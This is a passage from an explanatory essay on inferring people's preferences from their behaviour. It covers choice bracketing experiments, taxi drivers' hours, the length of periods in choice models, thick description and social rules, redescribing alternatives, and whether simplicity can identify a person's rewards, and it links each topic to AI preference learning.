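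In another problem, the inferred preference also depends on bracketing. People first chose between a sure $1,500 and an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,100. They also chose between a sure loss of $500 and an equal chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In the second choice, 67% gambled. If they were considering that choice alone, they were taking a risk to avoid a loss, which is common. But no combination of the two choices could leave them with less than they started with. An observer who assumed they were considering the total would therefore infer that most people enjoy risk even when they can only gain, which contradicts much other evidence.

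Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions narrowly. For this estimate, they assume that people have the same preferences and differ only in bracketing, so the figure could be wrong if attitudes to risk vary.

Ellis and Freeman (2020) also point out, in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, that choosing A and D rules out broad bracketing, but no answer to the two questions can rule out narrow bracketing, because a narrow bracketer with suitable tastes could choose any combination. They designed a test that could rule out either one.

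Suppose someone has $6 to spend in each of two shops and wants equal numbers of apples and oranges. In the first shop, apples cost $1 and oranges $2. In the second, the prices are reversed. A narrow bracketer buys two of each fruit in both shops, ending up with four apples and four oranges. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second, ending up with six of each. An observer who saw only the first receipt would conclude that the broad bracketer had no interest in oranges.

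Ellis and Freeman gave people five decisions, each with one or two parts, and paid them according to the total from one decision. Some parts appeared in more than one decision. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice whenever the same part appears, whatever else is in the decision. A broad bracketer may change that choice, but should choose the same total whenever two decisions offer the same set of possible totals. The researchers don't need to know what people like, because these tests check only whether some consistent preference could explain the choices.

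Ellis and Freeman ran the test with investments, with money divided between two strangers, and with imaginary goods that had a known cash value. In each experiment, 40 to 43% of people passed only the test for narrow bracketing, and 0 to 15% passed only the test for broad bracketing. The rest failed both. Ellis and Freeman also looked for the theory that best described each person, allowing for how many patterns of choice each theory permits. Narrow bracketing was best for 74%, broad bracketing for 13% and something in between for 6%. The 74% therefore includes many people whose choices didn't fit narrow bracketing exactly.

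The experiment with strangers is a real example of the misleading receipt. In one part of one decision, people divided $16 between two strangers, giving them $6.80 and $9.20 on average, which makes them look fairly unconcerned about equality. But the narrow bracketers gave a nearly equal $7.75 and $8.25 on average. The broad bracketers looked least fair in this part, giving $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other, but they gave $0 and $12 in the other part, so each stranger received exactly $14 in total.

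Ellis and Freeman also encouraged people to examine both parts before choosing. More people looked at both, but this had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. A program therefore can't assume that people considered two choices together just because both were on the screen. The experiments also don't show how people would group choices on their own, since the researchers had already divided each decision into parts.

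### Do taxi drivers choose their hours one day at a time?

Outside the laboratory, people often seem to group choices by when they make them. Ellis and Freeman describe a 1997 experiment in which Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters asked people how much to invest in a risky asset. People invested less when they decided and saw their returns one period at a time than when they decided for three periods in advance.

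In the same year, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler published a study of New York taxi drivers, who could choose when to end their shifts. Drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Camerer and colleagues suggested that many drivers had a daily income target and went home once they reached it. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* cites the study as evidence for narrow bracketing.

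Suppose a driver can earn $30 an hour on a busy day and $20 an hour on a quiet one. The table compares three ways to work 20 hours over the two days.

| Plan | Hours on the busy day | Hours on the quiet day | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $240 each day | 8 | 12 | $480 |
| Work the same hours each day | 10 | 10 | $500 |
| Work longer when pay is higher | 12 | 8 | $520 |

If an observer treats each day as a separate choice, a driver who follows the first plan seems to care a lot about earning $240 a day. If the observer treats the two days as one choice, the driver has given up $40 without working fewer hours, and the observer must infer another reason, perhaps that driving is more unpleasant when the streets are busy. A program based on the first inference might tell the driver when they were close to $240, while one based on the second might send them to quieter areas.

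In 2005, Henry Farber challenged the idea that drivers work toward a daily income target. Using records of individual trips, he found that the hours a driver had already worked predicted whether they would stop after a fare much better than the amount they had earned, which suggests that drivers stop because they are tired. Errors in recorded hours may also have affected the earlier result. Hourly pay is income divided by hours, so a record that overstates the hours also understates the pay, which can make it look as if drivers work longer when pay is low. Camerer and colleagues had tried to deal with this by using the earnings of other drivers on the same day.

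In 2008, Farber tested a model that allowed each driver to have an income target. He found that the targets would have to vary too much from day to day to be of much use in predicting when drivers stopped. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed his data in 2011 and defended a different kind of target, based on drivers' expectations about both hours and income. In their model, drivers dislike working longer or earning less than they expected. In 2015, Farber used a much larger set of electronic trip records and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, and that only a minority behaved as if they had a daily target.

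A simple daily target therefore seems to describe most drivers poorly, though income may still affect when they stop. The relevant period could be shorter than a day. In 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that money earned recently in a shift affected stopping more than money earned earlier in it. If drivers' expectations adjust during the shift, an observer who records only the day's total will miss this effect.

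Researchers usually can't change how a taxi driver's work is divided without also changing the work itself. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. One group chooses between 15 and 30 units of a task, with higher pay for 30. A second group must do 15 units and chooses whether to do 15 more, so its options have the same total work and pay as the first group's. A third group gets the same choice as the second but has no compulsory work. Broad bracketers, who consider the totals, should choose the same way in the first two groups. Narrow bracketers should choose the same way in the second and third groups, because they ignore the compulsory work.

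### How long is a decision in an economist's model?

Farber's question about whether a driver stops after each fare resembles those that economists study with dynamic discrete choice models. These models divide time into periods and allow one action in each. The modeller has to choose the length of the periods before estimating anything.

In a well-known 1987 model by John Rust, the head of maintenance at a bus company decides every month whether to replace each bus's engine or keep it running. A monthly period is convenient because the company recorded mileage monthly, but that doesn't show that the manager reconsidered every engine once a month.

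The length of the period affects the inferred preference. Suppose he keeps an engine in 90% of months, the chance of replacing it is constant, and β is 1. The observer can then calculate how much better keeping the engine must seem each time he decides.

| Assumed period | Chance of keeping the engine in each period | Inferred advantage of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| A month | 90% | 2.20 |
| A quarter of a month | 97.4% | 3.62 |
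| A thirtieth of a month | 99.6% | 5.65 |

The engines and the replacements are the same in every row. Shorter periods mean he has more opportunities to replace the engine in the model, so the inferred preference for keeping it must be stronger to explain why he rarely replaces it. When replacements are rare, dividing a period into k parts raises the inferred advantage of keeping the engine by about (ln k)/β, the same amount as the error from splitting one alternative into k copies. This advantage is the difference in Q, which includes future rewards, so a modeller can't correct it just by dividing each month's running costs by 30.

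In their August 2026 comparison of these models with IRL, Rawat and Rust show that both fields assume people maximise total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Both therefore assume a very broad bracket, even though they record choices one period at a time. To represent a taxi driver with a daily target, a modeller would have to put the daily bracket into the model by hand, by including the day's earnings in the state and adding a penalty for finishing below the target.

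Both fields also use the softmax formula. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to reasons the observer can't see. In the IRL methods that Rawat and Rust discuss, the formula comes from adding a reward for behaving unpredictably. They say it is unclear why people would care about being unpredictable.

The economists' version usually assumes that the invisible reasons in one period are independent of those in the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say modellers adopt it to make the calculations easier. The assumption becomes less plausible as periods get shorter. If a driver has a headache all evening, a model with ten-minute periods treats it as a new, unrelated reason to stop in each period.

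Rawat and Rust also give an extreme example of a wrong reward function that fits behaviour as well as the right one. The observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This always fits the data perfectly, whatever the person wants. Economists often get a single answer by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit perfectly but make wrong predictions when circumstances change.

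Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards, up to a constant. Changes in circumstances could also help reveal which choices a person considers together. Suppose fares rise, either for one evening or for a whole month. A driver with a fixed daily earnings target would go home early in both cases, while a driver who planned over the month would have more reason to work late if the rise lasted only one evening.

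## How do social meaning and context enter the description of a choice?

An observer can add up a taxi driver's earnings without asking what the money means to the driver. With other payments, what the person chose depends on what the payment means. Maya could send her brother $200 on her phone as a gift, a loan or the repayment of a debt, and her taps and bank balance would be the same in each case.

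### The twitch and the wink

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each rapidly contract their right eyelid, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at a friend. Geertz (1973) made the example famous among anthropologists in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. A camera would record the same movement from both boys, but only the winker is sending a message. He sends it deliberately, to one particular person, in a code they both know, and he hopes nobody else will notice.

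Ryle adds a third boy, who contracts his eyelid to make fun of a clumsy wink. If he is unsure he can mimic it well, he may first practise at home in front of a mirror.

| What the boy is doing | What he might want | What an observer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching | Nothing, or for the twitch to stop | That he can't control the movement |
| Winking | His friend to understand and the others not to notice | The code, and who the friend is |
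| Parodying a wink | To make his friends laugh | That someone else winked clumsily |
| Rehearsing the parody | To perform it well later | What he plans to do |

If all four movements look exactly alike, the recorded frames are equally probable under each description, so by Bayes' rule the observer's beliefs don't change. A better camera might help a little, since a parodist probably exaggerates. But most of the useful evidence is in the boy's surroundings, such as a friend who grins back or a mirror on the wall.

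Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelid" a *thin description* and a full account of the parody a *thick description*. He thought that contracting an eyelid on purpose, where a code makes this a signal, is winking, so the winker, like the twitcher, does only one thing. Anscombe took the same view of the man at the pump.

Descombes (2002) points out in *A confusion of tongues* that Ryle and Geertz meant different things by "thick description". For Ryle, it is a thin description with more information about how the person acts. For Geertz, anthropologists never have the thin description, because they start from what people tell them, which is already an interpretation. Ryle's version suits a program that works from video, since the camera records the eyelid's movement, while Geertz's suits one that works from annotators' labels.

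### What makes a movement count as a promise?

Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, gives a general form for the rules behind such codes, "X counts as Y in C." X is a thing, a person or a state of affairs, Y is a status that people collectively give to X, and C is a context. The status lets X do something that its physical structure alone would not allow. People can buy lunch with a banknote because it is accepted as money, which a chemical analysis of the paper would not explain. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle compares speaking to playing a game. Making certain sounds counts as making a promise, just as kicking a ball into a net counts as scoring a goal. Goldman's conventional generation depends on rules of this kind.

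| X: what the person does | C: the context | Y: what it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a hand | The chair has asked who is in favour | A vote |
| Raises a hand | An auctioneer has named a price | A bid |
| Hands over $200 | Neither person expects it back | A gift |
| Hands over $200 | Both people expect it back | A loan |
| Says "I'll pay you on Friday" | Her brother has asked for help | A promise |
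| Says "I'll pay you on Friday" | She is acting in a play | A line of dialogue |

A program that receives only X must give the same answer for both rows of each pair, however accurately it measures the movement. If researchers trained it on video from parliaments, it might label every raised hand a vote and usually be right, but only because the researchers supplied the context by choosing those videos.

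Context also determines which alternatives a person had. Someone who raises a hand to vote in favor could have voted against or abstained, while someone who raises a hand to bid could have let another person have the painting. An observer who confuses the two acts will compare the raised hand with the wrong alternatives.

Searle's formula fits Maya's transfer less well than it fits a banknote. He holds that money must have some physical form, even if only a blip on a computer disk. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, Barry Smith objects that nobody can buy anything with a blip, which he thinks records money but does not count as money. Either way, "her savings fall by $200" is true only because people accept certain bank records as settling who owns what. The financial description depends on social rules as much as the promise does, although it looks more objective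 because it contains a number.

### The guest who leaves the last apple

Social rules can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, describe Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes one when two are left.

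Let x stand for taking nothing, y for taking one apple and z for taking the other. C(S) is what she chooses from a set S:

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices violate a standard requirement that economists call condition α:

If S ⊆ T, y ∈ S and y ∈ C(T), then y ∈ C(S).

If someone chooses y from a set of options, they should also choose it from any subset that contains it. The guest violates this condition by choosing y when there are two apples but not when there is one.

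Suppose the observer records taking the last apple as a separate alternative, y*. The smaller set is then {x, y*}, which doesn't contain y, so condition α doesn't constrain her choice from it. Both choices also fit a single ranking, in which having an apple when another remains comes first, having nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

Noisy rationality has the same difficulty with the first description, because under Luce's axiom a second apple can't change the odds of taking the first one instead of nothing. Suppose an observer watches the guest at ten dinners with one apple left and ten with two, and she always does as Sen describes. If the observer records only "takes an apple" and "takes nothing", the best-fitting model assigns both actions the same reward and gives each of her choices a probability of 50%. Listing the two apples separately raises the probability only to 59%.

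This observer would conclude that the guest doesn't care about apples or chooses almost at random, even though she is entirely predictable. If taking an apple is worth 3 units more to her than taking nothing when another apple would be left, and 3 units less when it is the last one, then with β = 1 the model gives each of her choices a probability of about 95%.

Courtesy is only one possible reason for such a reversal. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This violates condition α, as the reversal with the second apple did. Here, though, the person learns something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, so an observer who attributed the reversal to good manners would misunderstand it.

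### If every difference counts, any choice is consistent

John Broome warned in 1991 that redescribing alternatives can make any pattern of choice look consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the problem with Broome's example of Maurice, who has three preferences:

- He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
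- He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him.
- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

These preferences go round in a circle, which violates *transitivity*, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But Maurice's reasons make sense. Dividing "home" into two outcomes removes the circle:

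home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to".

Filipović then describes Herb, who is choosing shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He explains that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb seems irrational, yet the same method produces a ranking for him, with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

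An observer can remove any circular preference this way, by dividing an alternative according to what else is on offer. Three alternatives form three pairs, which allow 2³ = 8 patterns of choice, and transitivity normally rules out two of them. With five alternatives, it rules out 904 of 1,024. If the observer may divide alternatives without limit, transitivity rules out no pattern at all.

In preference inference, if we put no limits on how we describe choices, we can fit any behavior without being able to predict what the person will do next. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We could infer that this person likes apples more than oranges, or that they place a value of 1 on exactly that sequence of purchases. The second explanation fits perfectly but doesn't help us decide what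 to offer them next.

An observer can detect this problem by predicting the choices before seeing them. Suppose the guest visits eight hosts, each with a different basket, and always follows her rule. An observer who uses politeness to predict each choice with a probability of 95% gives all eight a probability of 0.95⁸, or 66%. An observer who treats every basket as a new case, with two equally likely choices, gives all eight a probability of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Her behaviour is therefore about 170 times more probable under the politeness description. However, if the second observer could set the rewards after seeing the choices, their explanation would appear to fit better than politeness.

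### Which differences should count?

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may treat "home" as two outcomes. Presumably Herb may not do the same with "Fiat", because having Volkswagen on the list doesn't change what he will earn, so his preferences remain circular and irrational.

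The objection to Broome's rule is that somebody has to judge what it is rational to care about. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, not a single preference by itself. They can't accept the rule without giving up this view. Broome agrees that the two are incompatible, and he uses this as an argument against them.

Filipović adds that the judgement is often hard to make. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a rejected alternative. If feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice would have to ignore something that matters to him to be rational. What counts as cowardly also varies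 between cultures, so the same preferences could be rational in one place and irrational in another.

Broome's rule is better suited to deciding whether Maurice is rational than to finding out what he wants. If the designer of a travel program left out his fear of feeling silly because it seemed unreasonable, the program would keep recommending holidays he wouldn't enjoy. The designer still needs some limit on redescription, but it doesn't have to depend on what people may sensibly want.

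In 1996, James Dreier proposed a test that depends more on the person's own attitudes. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome", but he can imagine the comparison. If he genuinely ranks staying at home differently depending on the alternative, he should prefer this kind of staying at home to mountaineering, because it involves no cowardice. If he still prefers mountaineering, or never cared what the alternative to staying at home was, his preferences really are circular.

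Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test. Herb may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, but his choices would look no more reasonable. This is a serious problem for a theory of rationality, but less so for preference inference. If Herb's odd feelings are stable, an observer who knows about them will predict his choices correctly.

Mamou (2018) offers a different counterexample in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. Mauricette would fail Maurice's test, because she prefers the mountains to any kind of staying at home, yet her preferences seem reasonable. She would probably pass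 if the observer divided "Rome" instead of "home" and asked whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home. The test therefore seems useful only once the observer knows which outcome to divide. The observer can't learn that from three circular choices and would have to ask her.

Mamou also discusses Philip Pettit's view that people are moved by the properties of outcomes. If John goes to the cinema tonight, he will see a film he wants to see but disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him, so going is both attractive and unattractive to him. An observer who followed Pettit would list these properties and estimate how much each matters to John. In Maurice's case, cowardice could be one of the properties. Pettit thinks we have to rely on our ordinary understanding of people to decide which outcomes are the same. Mamou thinks this is not well enough supported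 and argues for a separate theory of how to represent a choice.

### Can an observer infer the rule someone is following?

Bossert and Suzumura explain the guest's behaviour without redescribing the apple. They treat a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a set of options with one the person may not choose from it. The guest's list has one entry, ({x, y}, y), which forbids taking the last apple. A ranking explains her behaviour if whatever she chooses ranks at least as high as everything else the norm permits. She takes an apple when two are left, which shows that she likes apples. When one is left, the norm permits her only to take nothing, so that choice is not evidence about whether she likes them.

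The two approaches can lead to different predictions. She will leave the last apple however hungry she is if taking it is forbidden, but she may take it after a day without food if taking it is merely undesirable. An observer who saw her only at ordinary dinners could not tell which explanation was right.

Bossert and Suzumura place no limits on which norms an observer may propose, so the danger that Broome described arises here too. An observer could explain any set of choices by supposing that a norm had forbidden everything else. Bossert and Suzumura don't endorse arbitrary norms, and their theorems take the norm as given. An observer who doesn't know the norm has to find evidence for it.

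Several rules can fit the guest's first two choices. For the table, we assume that she takes at most one piece of fruit and prefers apples to oranges and oranges to nothing.

| Rule she might be following | One apple | Two apples | One apple and one orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the last fruit of its kind | Nothing | An apple | Nothing |
| Never empty the basket | Nothing | An apple | The apple |
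| Take your second choice, unless several things tie for first | Nothing | An apple | The orange |

Nicholas Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed a version of the third rule in 1996. Bossert and Suzumura doubt that good manners require it when the fruits are different, since everyone else at the table might prefer oranges.

The third basket distinguishes the rules only if the observer knows the guest's tastes. If she preferred oranges and followed the second rule, she would also take the orange. An experimenter could first offer her the two fruits in private, to learn which she prefers when manners don't matter, and then show her the three baskets at a shared table. If she also left the last apple when eating alone, courtesy would be a less likely explanation.

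### Do preferences leave out what people value?

Even a correct ranking of the guest's alternatives would not contain the idea of politeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences therefore omit much of what matters about human values. They distinguish thin concepts, such as "better", from thick ones, such as "honest", "funny" or "healthy", which both describe and evaluate. A preference is thin because it ranks one thing above another without including a reason.

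Maya preferred sending her brother $200 to keeping it, perhaps out of generosity or perhaps because she was determined to keep her word. Her reason matters when circumstances change. If he asks for another $200 next month and she has promised nothing, generosity would probably lead her to send it, but keeping her word would give her no reason to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that an ordinary reward function has difficulty representing a promise. It scores a whole trajectory by adding up a reward for each step:

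U(trajectory) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)

Each reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state includes Maya's balance and the open app but not any earlier promise, paying has the same reward whether or not she promised to pay. A designer can add "has promised" to the state, but must first realise that promises matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using *temporal logics* instead, which are formal languages for writing rules about the order of events, such as "if she promises to pay, she later pays".

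Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the reply that values can be features of a reward function. A designer could score each action for honesty, helpfulness and cost, then learn how much weight the person gives to each. They see merit in this reply but raise two objections.

One argument against simple features is that values such as helpfulness are more complicated than observable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, a program has to infer what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. This is a good argument, but a designer could have a plan recogniser make those inferences and use its output as a feature.

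Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that adding weighted scores always produces a ranking or an exact tie, even when the person has neither. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say that one is better or that the two are equally good. If they eventually move, an observer who uses a reward function will record a preference for security.

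Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. The person evaluates the alternatives by each value separately, compares the values as far as possible, which may leave some alternatives unranked, and then decides. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to learn what each value means, so they suggest also using language models, which have learned how people use words like "honest" and "helpful". A language model could supply the general meaning of a promise, but it would also need the conversation in which Maya made hers to recognise that she was keeping it.

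## Is there a correct level of description?

Even with a transcript of the conversation in which Maya made her promise, an observer would have to decide whether "keeping a promise" describes her transfer better than "pressing glass" or "spending savings". Philosophers and AI researchers have defended four views. The correct description may be Maya's own, or it may be the one that predicts the most relative to its size. It may be impossible to determine the correct description from her behaviour. Or several levels may be valid, in which case it matters how she would like to be described.

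### Does the person know best?

Anscombe's "Why?" question gives the person's own answer a special role. People usually know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Maya can say at once that she is paying her brother, while an observer has to infer it.

Her kind of knowledge is useful when a habit misfires. Someone sets off for the shops on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the road to the office. An observer who saw only the route would infer that the driver wanted to go to work. The driver would say "I'm going to the shops", which is wrong about the route but right about what they want. Similarly, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a laptop user who keeps forgetting passwords. That user could explain that they wanted to read email, not reset a password. But people act on many habits without noticing. Someone who checks their phone eighty times a day may have no description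 of most of those checks, and may invent a reason if asked.

Self-deception is harder to deal with. Suppose a man sincerely says that he gives to charity to help the poor. He gives to all five appeals where the charity publishes donors' names and to none of the five where it doesn't. If he wanted to help, he might give with a probability of 0.7 each time. If he wanted admiration, he might give with a probability of 0.9 when the charity publishes names and 0.1 when it doesn't. His record is then about 850 times as probable if he wants admiration. His account doesn't change this ratio if a man who wanted admiration would be just as likely to say, and believe, that he wanted to help.

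People's accounts of themselves also change for trivial reasons. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer.

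In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the AI researcher Charlie Steiner accepts that people have first-person stories about what they value, but thinks an outside observer should give a story weight only if impersonal facts support it. This seems right for the donor, but it is too strict for the Saturday driver if the only impersonal fact is the route, though the observer could wait to see whether the driver turns round.

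Anscombe thought that explaining an action by its purpose describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions" (quoted in Dennett 1991, *Real Patterns*), rather than a mental process. If that order is in the actions, an outside observer can look for it too.

### Does the best description predict the most for its size?

Dennett uses a picture made of 900 black and white dots to explain what it means to find an order. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few dots out of place, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Identifying one dot takes about 10 bits, so nine misplaced dots add only about 90. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot record.

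He applies the same idea to people. If you throw a brick at someone, you can assume that they see it and don't want it to hit them, and easily predict that they will duck. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing light into the eye and signals through the nerves. Describing people in terms of beliefs and desires causes some errors, but it saves a great deal of calculation.

On this account, several descriptions can be real at once. Dennett imagines two observers who bet on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich from their bets. Which pattern is better depends on how dangerous the errors are and how much calculation the observer can do. All four records of Maya's transfer could therefore describe real patterns.

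Dennett accepts a surprising consequence of this. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently but are equally good at predicting her over the years. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett says that even if she does, this need not show that Brown had the better interpretation, because each observer expects some errors. That may be true of their overall records, but anyone responsible for Ella's safety would have a strong reason to prefer Brown's interpretation, because missing a suicide is far worse than wrongly predicting her dinner order.

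Steiner proposes a similar standard for preferences. He calls a preference *competent* if treating the person as having it helps to predict what they do in a wide range of situations. One way to measure this is to score a model of the person as follows:

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

A correct level of description must represent the person as an agent with preferences, and it should also allow for human limitations. For example, people never perform the physically possible actions that would cure cancer, but this doesn't show that they prefer cancer.

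The first section noted that the probabilities of social outcomes and of touch points weren't comparable. Counting bits makes them comparable if every model has to predict the same record, but the choice of record then affects the result. Suppose Maya's phone distinguishes 4,096 touch positions and her transfer takes 20 taps. A motor model that narrows each tap to 16 equally likely positions saves 8 bits per tap, or 160 in total. A model of her promises that predicts only whether she will pay saves at most 1 bit, if both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand. The motor model saves far more because most of the record describes her thumb movements. Steiner warns that competence does not measure importance. Someone may be unsure how to apply a value they care about deeply, yet be very consistent about something trivial.

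Selecting the model that predicts best can also yield the wrong preference, even when the observer has a good record. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but two mistakes would reduce its accuracy to 98%.

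Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that accuracy is too crude a measure. An observer could instead use the log score, which depends on the probability a model gave to what happened. The table applies this score to illustrative versions of the two models. Recording the 100 days would take 100 bits if the observer treated each day as a fair coin toss.

| Model | Probability it gives to each of the first 99 days | Probability it gives to day 100 | Bits needed to record all 100 days |
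|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys boring tasks | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Is working towards the goal, with good predictions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| Is working towards the goal, with slightly worse predictions | 0.94 | 0.94 | 8.9 |

The log score is higher for the better goal model, but a small loss of accuracy reverses this result. Small errors can do the same in the worst cases that Skalse and Abate studied.

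Subtracting complexity puts the goal model at a further disadvantage. Its advantage over the enjoyment model is at most 5.2 bits in this example, and 5 bits are only enough to pick one item from a list of 32. Describing the goal, and how the boring task leads to it, probably takes more than that. Steiner's score could therefore be higher for the enjoyment model after 100 days, even though the goal model predicts better.

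Steinhardt and Evans also warn that a model that represents the right mechanism can predict less accurately than one that leaves it out. In language technology, for example, models that treated language as a sequence of words predicted text better than models built around trees, even though linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure.

The enjoyment model does badly once circumstances change. Suppose a person is studying for an exam and the university cancels it on day 50. If the person stops studying, an enjoyment model that gave this a probability of 0.01 loses 6.6 bits on that day alone, more than the goal model gained over all 100 ordinary days. This is why Steiner's requirement that a preference predict well across many situations would help. Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest focusing on important predictions that seem closely tied to the reward function.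 But to identify those predictions, an observer must already have some idea of what the person might want.

### What can't behaviour and simplicity settle?

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that some of the ambiguity would remain even if an observer could predict a person perfectly. They explain behaviour with a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π.

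Without further assumptions, any reward function fits π, because the planner might produce π whatever the reward function is. Whatever an assistant with no other information did, its regret under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst possible regret.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity. Their proof that this isn't enough has four steps:

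1. Take the shortest pair (p, R) that fits the person. Running p on R produces π, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than the program for this pair.
2. A few more lines of code turn π into a planner that always produces π. Pair this planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
3. A few lines also turn π into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Pair this with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both parts gives another pair that fits.
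4. For any pair (p, R), define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair fits equally well and is almost exactly as simple.

Applied to Maya, the pairs look like this.

| Explanation | What Maya wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable one | To keep her promises | She plans fairly well, with ordinary lapses |
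| Indifferent | Nothing | She does what she does regardless |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid doing what she does | She always takes the worst action |
| The reasonable one reversed | To break her promises | She plans fairly well for the opposite of what she wants |

More observations can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour. Suppose the observer halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit in its program. If the reversed explanation is 3 bits longer than the reasonable one and the observer considers only those two, the reasonable one starts with a probability of 89% and stays there however long the observer watches Maya.

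Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that in the simplest explanations of human behaviour, people tend to be fully rational, so every decision they have ever made was the best available.

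Mindermann and Armstrong's other main claim, which they label a conjecture, is that the reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones in the middle rows of the table. They point out that a reasonable explanation has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method.

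These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces Maya's behaviour might work by representing her real wants and her real way of planning. The reasonable explanation would then be about as short as any other. Similarly, physicists don't usually conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws just because an empty universe with the law "then everything happens as it did" fits all the evidence. This reply somewhat weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the reversed pair, which would be nearly as simple as the reasonable explanation even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest of all.

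Mindermann and Armstrong assume a fixed list of states and actions, so someone has already chosen the level. They prove that, within that level, behaviour and simplicity can't determine what a person wants. They don't prove that every level is equally good, or that simplicity can't help to choose between a motor record and a social one. But letting the level vary would not remove the ambiguity, because all the explanations in the table would still be available at each level, and there would be explanations at other levels to consider too.

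### Do people have preferences about how an observer describes them?

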